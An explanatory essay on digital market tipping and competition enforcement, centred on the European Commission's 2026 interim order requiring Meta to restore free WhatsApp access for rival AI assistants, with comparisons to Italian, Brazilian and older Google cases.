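# Why regulators act faster on emerging AI markets than on entrenched ones, and whether that is right

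## What does it mean for a digital market to tip, and what can a regulator do about it?

A market tips when it moves from several rivals to one or two winners whose lead then reinforces itself. Economists use the term mostly for digital markets, and their usual example is web search, where Google has kept a share of more than 90% of users. Tipping matters to competition authorities, the public bodies that enforce competition (in American usage, antitrust) law, because it changes what they can achieve. In a contestable market, where a better or cheaper rival could still win users from the leader, ordering a company to stop a harmful practice may be enough. The same order may do very little against an entrenched position, meaning dominance that has lasted for years and rivals cannot realistically challenge by offering a better product.

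An authority that waits for proof of harm therefore risks arriving after the market has tipped, while one that moves early risks restraining a firm whose rivals would have done fine without help. The problem has become pressing with AI assistants, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes one early move, an order that Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp while the investigation continues. Judging the timing of such orders requires knowing what makes a market tip and which legal powers can take effect before it does.

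### Why size can feed on itself

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect is direct on a social network, because people want to be where their friends are. It is indirect on an online marketplace, because sellers attract buyers, who in turn attract more sellers. Network effects can also be negative. If a ride-hailing app gains passengers much faster than drivers, passengers wait longer for a ride.

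How much this matters depends on how fast a network's value grows with its size, and there is no agreed formula. Yoo (2020), in *Network Effects in Action*, reviews several. The best known, Metcalfe's law, starts from the number of possible connections among n users, (n² − n)/2. Four users have 6 possible connections and eight have 28, so if every connection is worth the same, total value grows roughly with the square of the number of users. But people value a few connections far more than the rest, so some researchers have proposed slower growth, in line with n log n. An advertising network's value may rise only in proportion to its audience. Yoo doubts that one formula could fit search engines, social media and online shops alike, and adds that an entrant often needs only a small cluster of users who value one another. Ride-hailing passengers, for example, care about the drivers in their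 own city. OpenTable, a restaurant booking service, succeeded only after it had concentrated on signing up enough restaurants in four cities.

Learning from user data can also tip a market. People don't usually choose a search engine because their friends use it, but a large user base provides queries and clicks that help the operator improve its results, especially for rare searches, and better results attract more users. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's guide *Market tipping* (2025) treats this as a separate force that matters more than the network effect in some markets. Its strength depends on how well the firm can use data to improve its service, since a large store of poor data is of little use.

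Economies of scale arise on the supply side. Software costs a lot to write and little to copy, so a firm with more users has a lower cost per user. The extreme case is a natural monopoly, such as water supply, where one firm can serve everyone most cheaply because a second set of pipes would be wasteful. A large digital platform can look like a natural monopoly even when it is network effects that protect it. To overcome economies of scale, an entrant has to match the leader's costs, but to overcome network effects, it has to get many users to switch at about the same time, when each would rather wait for the others.

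Switching costs make that harder still. They include fees, the effort of learning a new system, and the loss of playlists, records or contacts built up over years. They also encourage people to use only one provider (single-homing) rather than several side by side (multi-homing). Multi-homing strongly limits tipping because a small platform can gain users without persuading anyone to leave the large one. But people often don't multi-home even when they easily could. A second search engine is free and one click away, yet most people use only one. Several providers can still survive in a market where most people single-home. Most newspaper subscribers take one morning paper, yet many papers survive because readers want different things.

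### A worked example

Suppose that each user values a product at its quality plus b times the share of users that he or she expects it to have. The number b is the strength of the network effect. A rival's product is better than the leader's by 3 points, everyone agrees on this, and everyone picks one product. If users expect the leader to have a share s, its network is worth b × s to them, while the rival offers 3 + b × (1 − s). Users stay with the leader when

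s > 1/2 + 3/(2b).

With b = 10, the threshold is 65%. If people expect the leader's share to be above that, they all stay, and if they expect it to be below, they all leave, so either expectation comes true. With b = 5, the threshold rises to 80%. With b = 2, the formula gives 125%, which is impossible, so the better rival always wins, even against a leader that starts with every user. The dividing line is b = 3, where the network effect equals the rival's lead in quality.

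Suppose two markets each have a leader that is expected to keep 90% of users. A rival must be more than 8 points better to dislodge the leader in the first market, where b = 10, but only more than 1.6 points better in the second, where b = 2. The market shares are identical, but only the first leader is hard to challenge, so concentration alone does not prove that a market has tipped. An authority also needs to know how much better a rival would have to be to dislodge the leader.

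The same calculation can include switching costs, interoperability and differences in taste. If every user of the leader's product faces a switching cost of 2 points, the market with b = 2, which the better rival always won, now stays with a leader whose expected share exceeds 75%. Interoperability, the ability of competing products to work with one another, has the opposite effect. If users of each product get half the benefit of the other's network, b = 10 behaves like b = 5 and the threshold rises from 65% to 80%. With full interoperability, network size no longer affects the choice and the better product wins. Tastes also differ, and someone who rates the rival 12 points higher will leave even when b = 10 and everybody else stays.

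### The Danish authority's test

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority lists eleven factors that typically contribute to tipping. Five are discussed above: network effects, data advantages, scale, switching barriers and single-homing. The other six follow.

- **Digital ecosystems.** A firm with many connected services can draw users from one to the next, and an entrant in any one market faces the whole bundle.
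- **First-mover or first-leader advantages.** An early start can help, but the authority gives more weight to being first to reach a critical mass. Google, Chrome and Facebook were all latecomers.
- **Free services.** A price of zero removes one way for a rival to compete. The authority sees this as something that strengthens other factors and does not tip a market directly.
- **Similar products and similar tastes.** If most people want the same thing, one product can serve nearly all of them.
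- **Low interoperability.** This usually locks users in. The effect can reverse, though: a search engine that works in every browser may gather users faster for that reason.
- **A low pace of disruptive innovation.** The leader then has less reason to fear a new kind of product.

The authority applies the list in three steps. It assesses how far each factor is present, looks for features peculiar to the market, and examines how all of these interact. It then concludes that the market has tipped, is likely to tip, or is not likely to. No fixed number of factors is decisive, and the authority warns against counting one cause twice, as when single-homing is merely the result of high switching barriers. The conclusion also depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market. Too wide a definition can make a tipped market look competitive, and too narrow a one can do the reverse.

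The authority's most debatable claim is that network effects are essential to tipping but "seemingly not sufficient" on their own. The worked example appears to contradict this, since the market tips at b = 10 with no other force in the formula, but the example builds in some of the other factors by assuming that everyone has the same taste, that each person uses only one product, and that the two products do not connect. Relaxing any of these assumptions far enough weakens the result or removes it. The authority grants that in theory a network could outweigh everything else, and says only that in practice further conditions seem necessary. It bases this on the economic literature and case studies of five markets, which are a reasonable basis for a checklist but a weak one for a general rule, so it is right to say "seemingly".

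Tipping isn't always bad for consumers, either. If the leader's product has a quality of zero and b stays at 10, each user gets 10 points of value when everyone uses it. If the market splits evenly, the leader's users get 5 and the rival's get 8, so everyone is worse off than if they all used the inferior product. They would do best if they all used the rival's product, where each would get 13. This calculation leaves out what happens afterwards, when a winner without serious competition can raise prices, show more advertising or stop improving the service. These harms are the usual argument against letting a market tip, and they may well outweigh the gain, but that has to be shown in each market. The Danish authority holds that tipping alone does not justify intervention, and that an authority should look for evidence of harm or of significant barriers to rivals.

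### The tools, from earliest to latest

A regulator can start with a market study because it requires no suspicion against anyone. The authority collects information from firms and publishes what it finds. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority did this for online platforms and digital advertising in 2020, and concluded that multi-homing can help to stop a market from tipping. A study binds nobody, but some authorities, including the British one, can also open a market investigation that ends in remedies for the market as a whole. *Intervention Triggers and Underlying Theories of Harm* (Motta, Peitz and Schweitzer, 2021) considers such a power for the European Commission and identifies harms it could address where no firm is dominant yet or where a dominant firm may arise, cases that the ordinary law on abuse of dominance fits badly.

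**Merger review** is also forward-looking. Large deals generally need clearance before they close, so an authority can block a purchase that would remove a future competitor. Reviewers have to predict how the market would develop with and without the deal. The Commission published a draft revision of its merger guidelines in April 2026, and Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Announces Wide-Ranging Reform of Merger Guidelines* (2026) describes a shift towards more dynamic, forward-looking control and a greater readiness to credit the benefits of scale. Because merger review covers only acquisitions, it cannot restrain a firm that outgrows its rivals without buying them.

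**Ex ante rules** are duties that bind named firms in advance, without proof of an abuse in each case. The main European example, the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA) of 2022, contains about twenty obligations on matters such as data access, self-preferencing and interoperability. They apply to firms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market, run a platform that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users, and hold an "entrenched and durable" position.

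The Commission normally uses numerical thresholds to judge whether a firm meets these conditions. It presumes a significant impact if the firm offers the same service in at least three member states and has either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. According to EUbusiness, a service counts as an important gateway if it has more than 45 million monthly end users and more than 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. If the service has met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years, the Commission also presumes that the firm's position is entrenched and durable. A firm may try to rebut these presumptions.

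The first round of designations covered 22 services run by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The firms had six months to comply, according to Macfarlanes' *The European Commission designates six gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act*. The DMA can apply to an established platform before it does anything wrong, but a new service has to spend three financial years above the threshold before the usual presumption applies, and the firm then has six months to adapt. The DMA can also cover firms whose positions are not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be.

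**Interim measures** are temporary orders made during an investigation to prevent serious and irreparable harm before the final decision. They are a form of ex post enforcement, action under general competition law against conduct that has already taken place, but they take effect while the case is still open. The Commission has to satisfy two conditions:

1. There is a prima facie infringement, meaning that at first sight the firm has broken competition law.
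2. The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition.

The European Union's *Interim Measures in Antitrust Investigations* (2022), a note to the OECD, explains how the Commission interprets the tests for infringement and urgency. The Commission needs only "serious doubts" about the legality of the conduct to meet the first test, and need not show that a breach is more likely than not. Urgency requires a threat of damage to competition as such, and the ruin of one complainant is neither necessary nor sufficient. The risk must be tangible, but the damage need not be imminent, and the Commission argues that in digital markets it often builds up over the months and years of an investigation. Damage is irreparable if the final decision could no longer put it right. This could happen in a market close to tipping, because once the leader's expected share has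 passed the threshold, users stay even if the offending practice ends. The measure must also be proportionate, which depends partly on whether its own effects could be reversed.

The Commission issued its first such order under its current procedural law, Regulation 1/2003, against the chip maker Broadcom, whose contracts pushed customers to buy almost exclusively from it. The Commission opened formal proceedings and sent its objections on 26 June 2019, received Broadcom's reply in July, held a hearing in August and issued the order on 16 October, sixteen weeks after the opening. It had begun a preliminary inquiry in 2018. The WhatsApp order is the second. For comparison, the Commission made 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024).

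The legal test may partly explain why interim measures are rare. The European Commission found in its report on *the legal framework for and the use of interim measures* (2024) that 15 national authorities in the EU work under the same test and 12 under a less strict one. Denmark requires serious harm, but the harm need not be irreparable, and in Austria prima facie evidence of an infringement is enough. Procedure is another obstacle. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in a consultation paper that the present steps rule out interim measures in cases of "extreme" urgency. MLex reported in *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) that the Commission planned to propose a reform in that quarter, and that agreement among member states was not expected before 2027.

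A **final abuse decision** comes last. EU law forbids only the abuse of dominance, so a firm that wins a whole market with a better product has broken no rule. The Commission has to establish both dominance and abuse on a full assessment of the evidence, and it faces no legal deadline. By the time it decides, an order to stop the practice may not be enough. In the worked example with b = 10, a leader expected to hold 90% of users keeps all of them after the abuse ends, even though the rival's product is better. An interoperability order could change that only if it gave each product's users more than five-eighths of the benefit of the other's network.

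## Are regulators really moving faster on AI than they did on earlier digital markets?

The European Commission ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants 237 days after Meta announced their exclusion. Google began to favour its own shopping service in European search results in 2008, and the Commission did not order it to stop until more than nine years later. This difference is weak evidence that regulators have become far quicker, because the WhatsApp order was temporary and the Google order was a final decision. Meta also published its ban in its terms, while outsiders had to infer Google's ranking practice. Moreover, the WhatsApp order applied to a long-established messaging platform, whereas authorities have mostly limited themselves to studying the companies that build AI.

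### From the ban to the order

Businesses connect their own systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API, mostly to deal with customers. Until October 2025, its terms did not prohibit using it to offer a general-purpose assistant, so people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity, and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke on WhatsApp. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* that OpenAI put the number of people who used ChatGPT this way at 50 million.

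Meta changed the terms on 15 October 2025. According to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*, the new terms barred companies whose main offering on WhatsApp was the AI itself, but still let businesses use AI as a supporting feature. New providers could not join from that day, and existing ones had until 15 January 2026 to leave. From then on, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant on the app in most of Europe.

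The Commission opened formal proceedings on 4 December 2025, 50 days after the announcement and before the ban reached the existing providers. On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta a statement of objections, which sets out the case a company has to answer, and said it intended to impose interim measures. Meta replied on 2 March. Two days later it published a new policy that let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission then had to assess the fee, and on 15 April it sent a supplementary statement with the preliminary finding that the fee had the same effect as the ban (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). It held an oral hearing on 5 May and issued the order on 9 June.

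Meta had five working days to restore free access on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. If it fails to comply, the European Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

The Commission and its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, each got a date wrong when they announced the order. The Commission's press release dated its only earlier interim order under the current rules, against Broadcom, to 2009. The correct year is 2019, which Ribera gave in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). But Ribera dated the first WhatsApp objections to 6 March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) announced them on 9 February, and Meta replied to them on 2 March, four days before the date Ribera gave.

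### Why the Commission thought it could not wait

The Commission published its full decision on 20 October 2026. It first found, provisionally, that Meta had been dominant in consumer messaging across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023. The law firm Steptoe explains in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* that the Commission based this finding on WhatsApp's large European user base and on network effects that make it hard for people to leave.

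The Commission found an apparent abuse in Meta's refusal to give rival assistants access. If a dominant firm has never shared something, EU law generally treats a refusal to share it as an abuse only when competitors cannot do without it. The Commission can meet a lower standard when a firm withdraws access it has already granted, especially to something it opened to outsiders voluntarily. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a commentary on the Italian case, draws a similar conclusion from the EU court's Android Auto judgment, which concerned access to Google's system for cars. Meta built the business interface for other companies to use, so on this reading it could not shut out competing assistants. However, a platform that expects such treatment has a reason to keep its next interface closed from the start.

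The Commission's case for urgency is that smaller AI assistants could suffer lasting harm while it investigates. These assistants can still challenge the large ones, but if they lose access to WhatsApp, they lose users and the data those users generate, and Meta AI may gain both. A final decision several years later could restore access, but it could not bring back firms that had closed or undo Meta's lead. Ribera argued that by then "the market could have tipped", as had happened in digital markets before. As in the Broadcom case, the Commission treated the threat of gradual harm as enough to justify urgency.

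Meta contested parts of this reasoning. According to the summary in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, it argued that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments.

Some assistants probably need WhatsApp more than others. ChatGPT has its own app and website, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had 800 million weekly users, so the 50 million on WhatsApp were a small part of its audience, even allowing for differences in how OpenAI counted them. Luzia and Zapia are more exposed to the ban. The two start-ups complained to CADE, the Brazilian competition authority, that it could close the market for AI services built around instant messaging. The Commission also emphasised small firms and new entrants, and its argument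 is strongest there. But losing a few small assistants would harm competition itself only if they, or others like them, had a reasonable chance of putting pressure on the leaders.

A Meta spokesperson argued that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). Heavy traffic may be a good reason to limit messages or charge for them, but it is a weaker reason to exclude every rival assistant. The Brazilian tribunal found total exclusion disproportionate.

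The fee is harder to judge. Ribera said it was too high for competitors to sustain, but gave no figure. The only amount in the coverage of the case is $0.0625 for each message outside Meta's standard templates. That figure applies to Brazil and comes from *Meta to open WhatsApp Business API to rival AI chatbots in Brazil*, an article on Blockport, a minor trade site. At that price, a user who received ten replies a day would cost the provider $18.75 over 30 days. That is close to the price of a typical paid subscription, and most users of AI assistants pay nothing. If Meta charged a similar fee in Europe, a free assistant could not have covered it from ordinary advertising, so the Commission's conclusion is plausible.

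Meta objected that other businesses pay for the same product, and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The objection has some force, because OpenAI can afford to pay something and the order gives it free access. The Commission set the price at zero because that was the price before the dispute. Ribera stressed that Meta only had to return to its earlier practice, without building anything new. That also makes the order relatively easy to undo if Meta wins, although Meta would not automatically recover the fees it could have charged in the meantime.

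The Digital Markets Act was designed for speed, but it did not help the Commission here. WhatsApp is already subject to the Act, but the Commission can impose interim measures under it only for an apparent breach of one of its listed duties. Steptoe's lawyers found that none of those duties fitted the case. The interoperability duty for messaging, for example, covers rival messaging services but not AI assistants that want to use a business interface. The Commission had to use general competition law instead to deal with conduct that the Act's drafters had not foreseen.

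### Appeal and effects so far

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) describes the case as a test of the Commission's rare use of interim measures. A precedent from 2001 gives Meta some hope. That year the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, under earlier procedural rules. The court suspended them within a few months because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal assessment and did not consider the harm irreparable. The Commission later withdrew them.

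An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, and the WhatsApp order has had a visible effect. ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp across the European Economic Area on 13 July 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT is back on WhatsApp, the EU forced Meta to do it* reports that the rollout was gradual and that some users said WhatsApp had suspended their accounts after they received a message from ChatGPT. Neither Meta nor OpenAI had explained the suspensions.

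It is less clear how completely Meta had shut rivals out just before the order. Crofts (2026), in *Meta gets EU interim injunction to keep WhatsApp open for AI bots*, reported that Meta had already paused the rollout of its new policy, but Ribera maintained that access was still blocked in practice. The two accounts are compatible if rivals saw no point in returning while Meta might still charge the fee, and ChatGPT did stay away until the order was in force.

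That absence lasted 179 days. If the Commission is right that this was a critical period for AI assistants, rivals went without WhatsApp for nearly half a year of it, even under an unusually fast procedure. ChatGPT's return is also weak evidence of whether the order will achieve its purpose, because OpenAI was never the company most likely to disappear. A smaller assistant reaching a large audience through WhatsApp would be better evidence, but that would take more than a few months.

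### Italy and Brazil acted sooner

The Italian Competition Authority was already investigating Meta when the ban appeared. It had opened a case in July 2025 because Meta had added Meta AI to WhatsApp without users asking for it. On 25 November it widened the case to cover the new terms and began a procedure for interim measures. On 22 December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy (Digital Policy Alert, *Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend application of WhatsApp business solution terms*), 68 days after Meta announced them and 24 days before existing providers had to leave. The order let Italian users keep the assistants that people elsewhere in the EU lost in January.

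The authority's reasons resembled the Commission's. It pointed to the exponential growth of AI assistants and to opportunities to train models that it considered "unrepeatable". The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025), which announced the order, reports that it also found a risk of serious and irreparable harm. Kirkwood, drawing on a review of EU enforcement, suggests that national authorities were quicker in this case partly because they face a lower legal threshold. That may be true in some countries, but the Italian authority described the harm in the same words as the Commission. Its speed is better explained by its already open case and shorter procedure. It gave Meta a week to submit arguments and issued the order 27 days after starting the interim procedure. The Commission needed 187 days from the opening of its case, partly because Meta changed its policy during that time.

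In Brazil, Luzia and Zapia complained on 21 November 2025. CADE ordered Meta to suspend the terms on 12 January 2026, three days before the ban was due to apply to existing providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction*. CADE's tribunal unanimously rejected Meta's appeal on 4 March. In an opinion for the tribunal, the commissioner responsible for the case wrote of "the need for increasingly swift action" in digital markets (CADE, 2026).

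After the Brazilian order, Meta readmitted the chatbots but announced a charge per message. It argued that the order had only forbidden it to exclude them, and that the charge was commercially reasonable. CADE's tribunal held that restoring competition meant restoring the original terms, including free access, and on 23 April it confirmed a daily fine of 250,000 reais (about $50,000). According to Meta's account in MLex's *Meta says São Paulo court has suspended daily fine over WhatsApp, AI* (2026), a federal court in São Paulo suspended the fine six days later and told the two sides to seek a settlement. The Commission avoided this dispute because it acted later. By June it had seen the fee and could write free access into its order.

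### The older cases

The table compares the EU's WhatsApp case with four older ones. For the American cases, the opening date is when the government sued.

| Case | Conduct began | Opening | First binding order | Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp and AI assistants (EU) | October 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026, interim | Appeal filed in August 2026 |
| Google Shopping (EU) | January 2008 | November 2010 | June 2017 | September 2024, upheld by the highest court |
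| Google Android (EU) | 2011 | April 2015 | July 2018 | September 2022, largely upheld by the General Court |
| Google search (US) | Mid-2000s | October 2020 | September 2025 | August 2024, Google found liable |
| Instagram and WhatsApp purchases (US) | 2012 and 2014 | December 2020 | None | November 2025, Meta won at trial |

In the Shopping case, the Commission objected that Google gave its own price-comparison service a prominent place in search results and pushed rival services down. The Android case concerned contracts that required phone makers to install Google's search app and browser to get its app store. In the American search case, the Justice Department challenged payments to Apple and others that made Google the default search engine. The Federal Trade Commission sued to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

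Long delays in these cases had more than one cause. *Two Views on Regulating Competition in Generative AI* (van der Veer and Bostoen, 2024) points out that Google was dominant in search by the early 2000s. The Commission did not open its investigation until 2010, and then took more than six years to decide. The American authorities looked at both Google and Meta much earlier than the table suggests. The Federal Trade Commission let the Instagram purchase proceed in 2012, and in January 2013 it closed an investigation of Google's search practices without suing over them. A faster procedure would have changed little there, because the authorities had the chance to act early and decided against it.

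### Is the comparison fair?

The WhatsApp order is provisional, while the Shopping and Android decisions were final, which is the most obvious difficulty with comparing their speed. The Commission's main investigation of Meta is still open, and the interim order can run until June 2029, three and a half years after the case opened. An investigation into an alleged infringement lasts almost four years on average, according to a study for the Commission that Kirkwood cites. Ribera hopes to decide before the order expires, but if the Commission takes most of that time, its final decision will come only slightly sooner than in an average case.

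The Broadcom case is a fairer comparison for the WhatsApp order. The Commission took 16 weeks from opening that case to issuing an interim order, against almost 27 for WhatsApp. Its fastest order of this kind therefore concerned a maker of chips for television boxes and modems, not AI. Two cases cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that the choice of legal tool affects the timetable at least as much as the subject does.

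But the choice of tool is part of what has changed. The Commission already had the power to impose interim measures when it opened the Shopping case in 2010, but did not use it. It could have asked then whether rival shopping services would survive a long investigation, much as it asked about AI assistants in 2026. Ribera has also promised to use the power again "if similar circumstances arise".

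The time between the start of the conduct and the opening of a case does not depend on whether the eventual order is interim or final. By this measure the Commission still moved much faster on WhatsApp, opening the case after 50 days, compared with almost three years for Google Shopping and about four for Android. But Meta made the Commission's task easier by announcing its ban in writing, with a start date, so affected companies could complain before the ban applied to them. Google's rivals first had to work out why they were losing traffic, and then persuade the Commission that the cause was more than an ordinary improvement in search. The Commission's quick response to a written ban does not show that it would spot a hidden practice in an AI market any sooner than it did in search.

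The selection of cases exaggerates the contrast further. Google Shopping took six years and seven months from opening to decision, well above the average, and has become the standard example of slow enforcement. The WhatsApp case attracts attention because it was quick, so the two cases are at opposite ends of a range. Even allowing for all this, the Commission deliberately moved early against Meta. It is still uncertain how far this reflects a general change, because the Commission has issued only one such order on AI.

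### Old platforms and AI companies

The Commission could act quickly partly because it could easily make a provisional case that Meta was dominant in messaging. It did not have to show that any company was dominant in AI assistants, because the alleged abuse was using an entrenched position in one market to gain an advantage in another. An AI start-up with no such position could have barred rivals from its own service without breaking the rules on dominance.

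The EU's next major step on AI assistants followed the same pattern. On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google how to give competing assistants equal access to functions of its Android phones, as the law firm Hausfeld reports in *Reaching tipping point*. The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act, which covers Android as an established platform. Google has until 1 August 2027 to carry out most of the measures, whereas Meta had five working days. However, Google has to do new technical work, while Meta only had to restore an old arrangement.

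Authorities have treated the developers of AI models differently. In early 2024, van der Veer and Bostoen found that authorities had mostly gathered information, and knew of no investigation into abuse of dominance in generative AI. The British and Portuguese authorities had published reports, and the Commission had asked for contributions. In *A Database of Antitrust Initiatives Targeting Generative AI*, Schrepel (2024) and two students set out to list every effort by competition authorities concerning the technology. The database includes initiatives that only mention generative AI, so its length reflects official attention and is a poor guide to how often authorities have ordered AI companies to do anything.

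Regulators did start examining AI early. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began a review of the large models behind AI assistants in May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, and published its first report that September. Its study of online platforms came in 2020, after Google and Facebook had been dominant for many years. The authority also examined whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger, and concluded in March 2025 that it did not qualify for review. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about AI partnerships from Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in January 2024, and its staff published their findings a year later. Neither agency required an AI company to change its conduct as a result of these inquiries.

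Where American and British authorities have gone further, they have usually relied on Google's established position in search. In September 2025 an American court barred exclusive distribution deals for the Gemini app as well as for Google Search, in a case that began with search deals. In October 2025 the British authority designated Google under a new regime for powerful digital firms, nine months after opening its investigation. The designation covers the AI-generated answers in Google's search engine but not the Gemini assistant.

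## Why do regulators act sooner on AI?

Authorities quickly issued orders against Meta but have shown restraint towards the companies that build AI, and an explanation of the timing has to account for both.

Officials say they acted too late last time. Competition lawyers point to better tools, and some cases need only a simple order. Political explanations focus on who would lose from a change and on Europe's wish to depend less on foreign technology. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a dilemma that gives regulators reasons both to act early and to wait. Each explanation would leave different evidence in the record.

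| Proposed cause | What the record should then show |
|---|---|
| Regret over past delay | Authorities that express regret act early wherever a market might tip |
| Better tools and simpler orders | Speed depends on the legal power and the remedy, whether or not the case concerns AI |
| Few people depend on the arrangement yet | Authorities stop new practices and hesitate over old ones, even where change is technically easy |
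| European autonomy | The EU acts before others do, and European firms gain most |
| Uncertainty about a new technology | Early action is temporary, mild or confined to studies |

### The officials' own reason

When Ribera announced the WhatsApp order, she said, "We have learned our lessons from developments in technology markets in the past." She added that slow action might in some cases have let dominant firms become too entrenched to challenge, and that serious harm to competition could be "almost impossible to repair".

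Other authorities had been making the same argument since 2023. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in May of that year that "the hard-learned history" of Web 2.0, the social networks and online platforms of the 2000s, should not repeat itself, according to The Hill's *FTC chair says agency watching for ‘unfair or deceptive’ AI use*. In a later speech, she said officials in the early 2000s had mistakenly thought that digital markets moved so fast that market power would correct itself, and that the government should therefore not intervene (summarised in ML Strategies' *FTC Chair Khan* (2024)).

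When Sarah Cardell, the head of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), asked in April 2024 whether authorities could have responded faster to the large platforms, she answered "almost certainly 'yes'" (Cardell, in *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*). Three months later the competition chiefs of the EU, Britain and the United States promised to address risks in AI "before they become entrenched or irreversible harms" (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024), in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*). Andreas Mundt, the head of the German competition authority, said it was essential to identify abuses early, according to MLex's *AI markets must stay open in view of Big Tech's clout* (2025). A group of civil society organisations pressed regulators to go further, arguing in a submission to the European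 Commission, published by the AI Now Institute, that regulators' hesitation had let the technology giants rise and that enforcement after the fact would again come too late.

Ribera's words alone are weak evidence of motive. The Commission can legally impose interim measures only if there is a risk of irreparable damage, so anyone defending such an order would have to say the harm was hard to repair. Khan and Cardell had no order to defend, so their statements are better evidence that officials believe such harm is hard to repair.

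Margrethe Vestager, Ribera's predecessor, gave the most careful version in her speech *Making Artificial Intelligence Available to All* (European Commission, February 2024). She argued that if AI developed as Web 2.0 had, authorities should respond faster than before but still leave time for the benefits of disruption. But she doubted that it would, for three reasons. Many of the main AI companies already held power in neighbouring markets, unlike the pioneers of Web 2.0, who had started in markets with no incumbents. Everyone expected AI to be transformative, while almost nobody had foreseen how far social media would reach. And AI developers needed data, cloud computing and chips on a scale that few newcomers could afford.

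Her account of the earlier delay is less convincing. She said the need to act had become clear around 2014, the year she took office. The Commission was already investigating Google Shopping by then, so failure to notice the problem does not explain the long wait for a decision in that case. Not everyone who regrets the delay concludes that authorities should have stepped in at the start. *The AI Act Shouldn’t Stifle the Market Dynamics*, an interview published by the German economic research institute ZEW, includes both a complaint about lawsuits lasting six to eight years and the view that a market must be allowed to develop first.

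### Better tools and simpler orders

Authorities have more technical staff and wider powers than they had in the 2000s. The competition lawyers Gilbert and Tremolada note in *GenAI and Antitrust* that the CMA has set up a data and technology unit and that the Commission's competition department has appointed a chief technology officer. They also list seven countries, including Britain, Germany and Italy, whose authorities can order remedies after a market investigation. Germany has separate powers over the largest technology firms. Mundt describes these as a faster way to intervene, according to MLex's *Germany’s antitrust tech powers work despite Big Tech lobbying, Mundt says*.

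None of this mattered much in the WhatsApp case. The ban was published, so nobody needed data scientists to detect it, and the Commission used a power it had held since 2004.

Complainants probably helped more. Ribera said that half of them were American AI companies, which can afford good lawyers and know the market. The Commission had also been gathering information for some time. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024) reports that the Commission's 2024 consultation on generative AI drew around 120 contributions, mostly from companies and business representatives, and that officials had already asked about deals to pre-install AI models on new devices. But regulators had rich complainants in older markets too. Microsoft lodged a formal complaint against Google in 2011, and the Commission issued its first decision against Google six years later.

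A better explanation is that the order was simple, so the Commission did not have to design anything. Jonathan Kanter, then head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, saw this as a general advantage of intervening in real time: "you can be less invasive" (quoted by PYMNTS). Google got a much longer deadline for opening Android to rival assistants, which fits this explanation. The longer deadline shows only that a redesign takes longer to carry out, but a redesign also gives the two sides far more to argue about before the decision.

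### Who would lose from a change

People who build a business on an arrangement have a reason to defend it, so a practice should be politically easier to stop while it is new. New practices are often technically easier to undo as well, so the two effects are hard to separate. Google's payments to Apple and others for making it the default search engine help separate them, because ending the payments would take no engineering. The American court that barred Google's exclusive deals still declined to ban the payments, partly because a ban would harm companies that had come to rely on the money.

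Meta's exclusion of rival assistants had been fully in force for less than five months when the Commission acted, and hardly anyone except Meta had come to depend on it. But many already depended on the earlier open access, including the makers of small assistants, who had built their services around WhatsApp and complained as soon as Meta threatened to remove them. The order therefore protected an established set of vested interests against a newer one.

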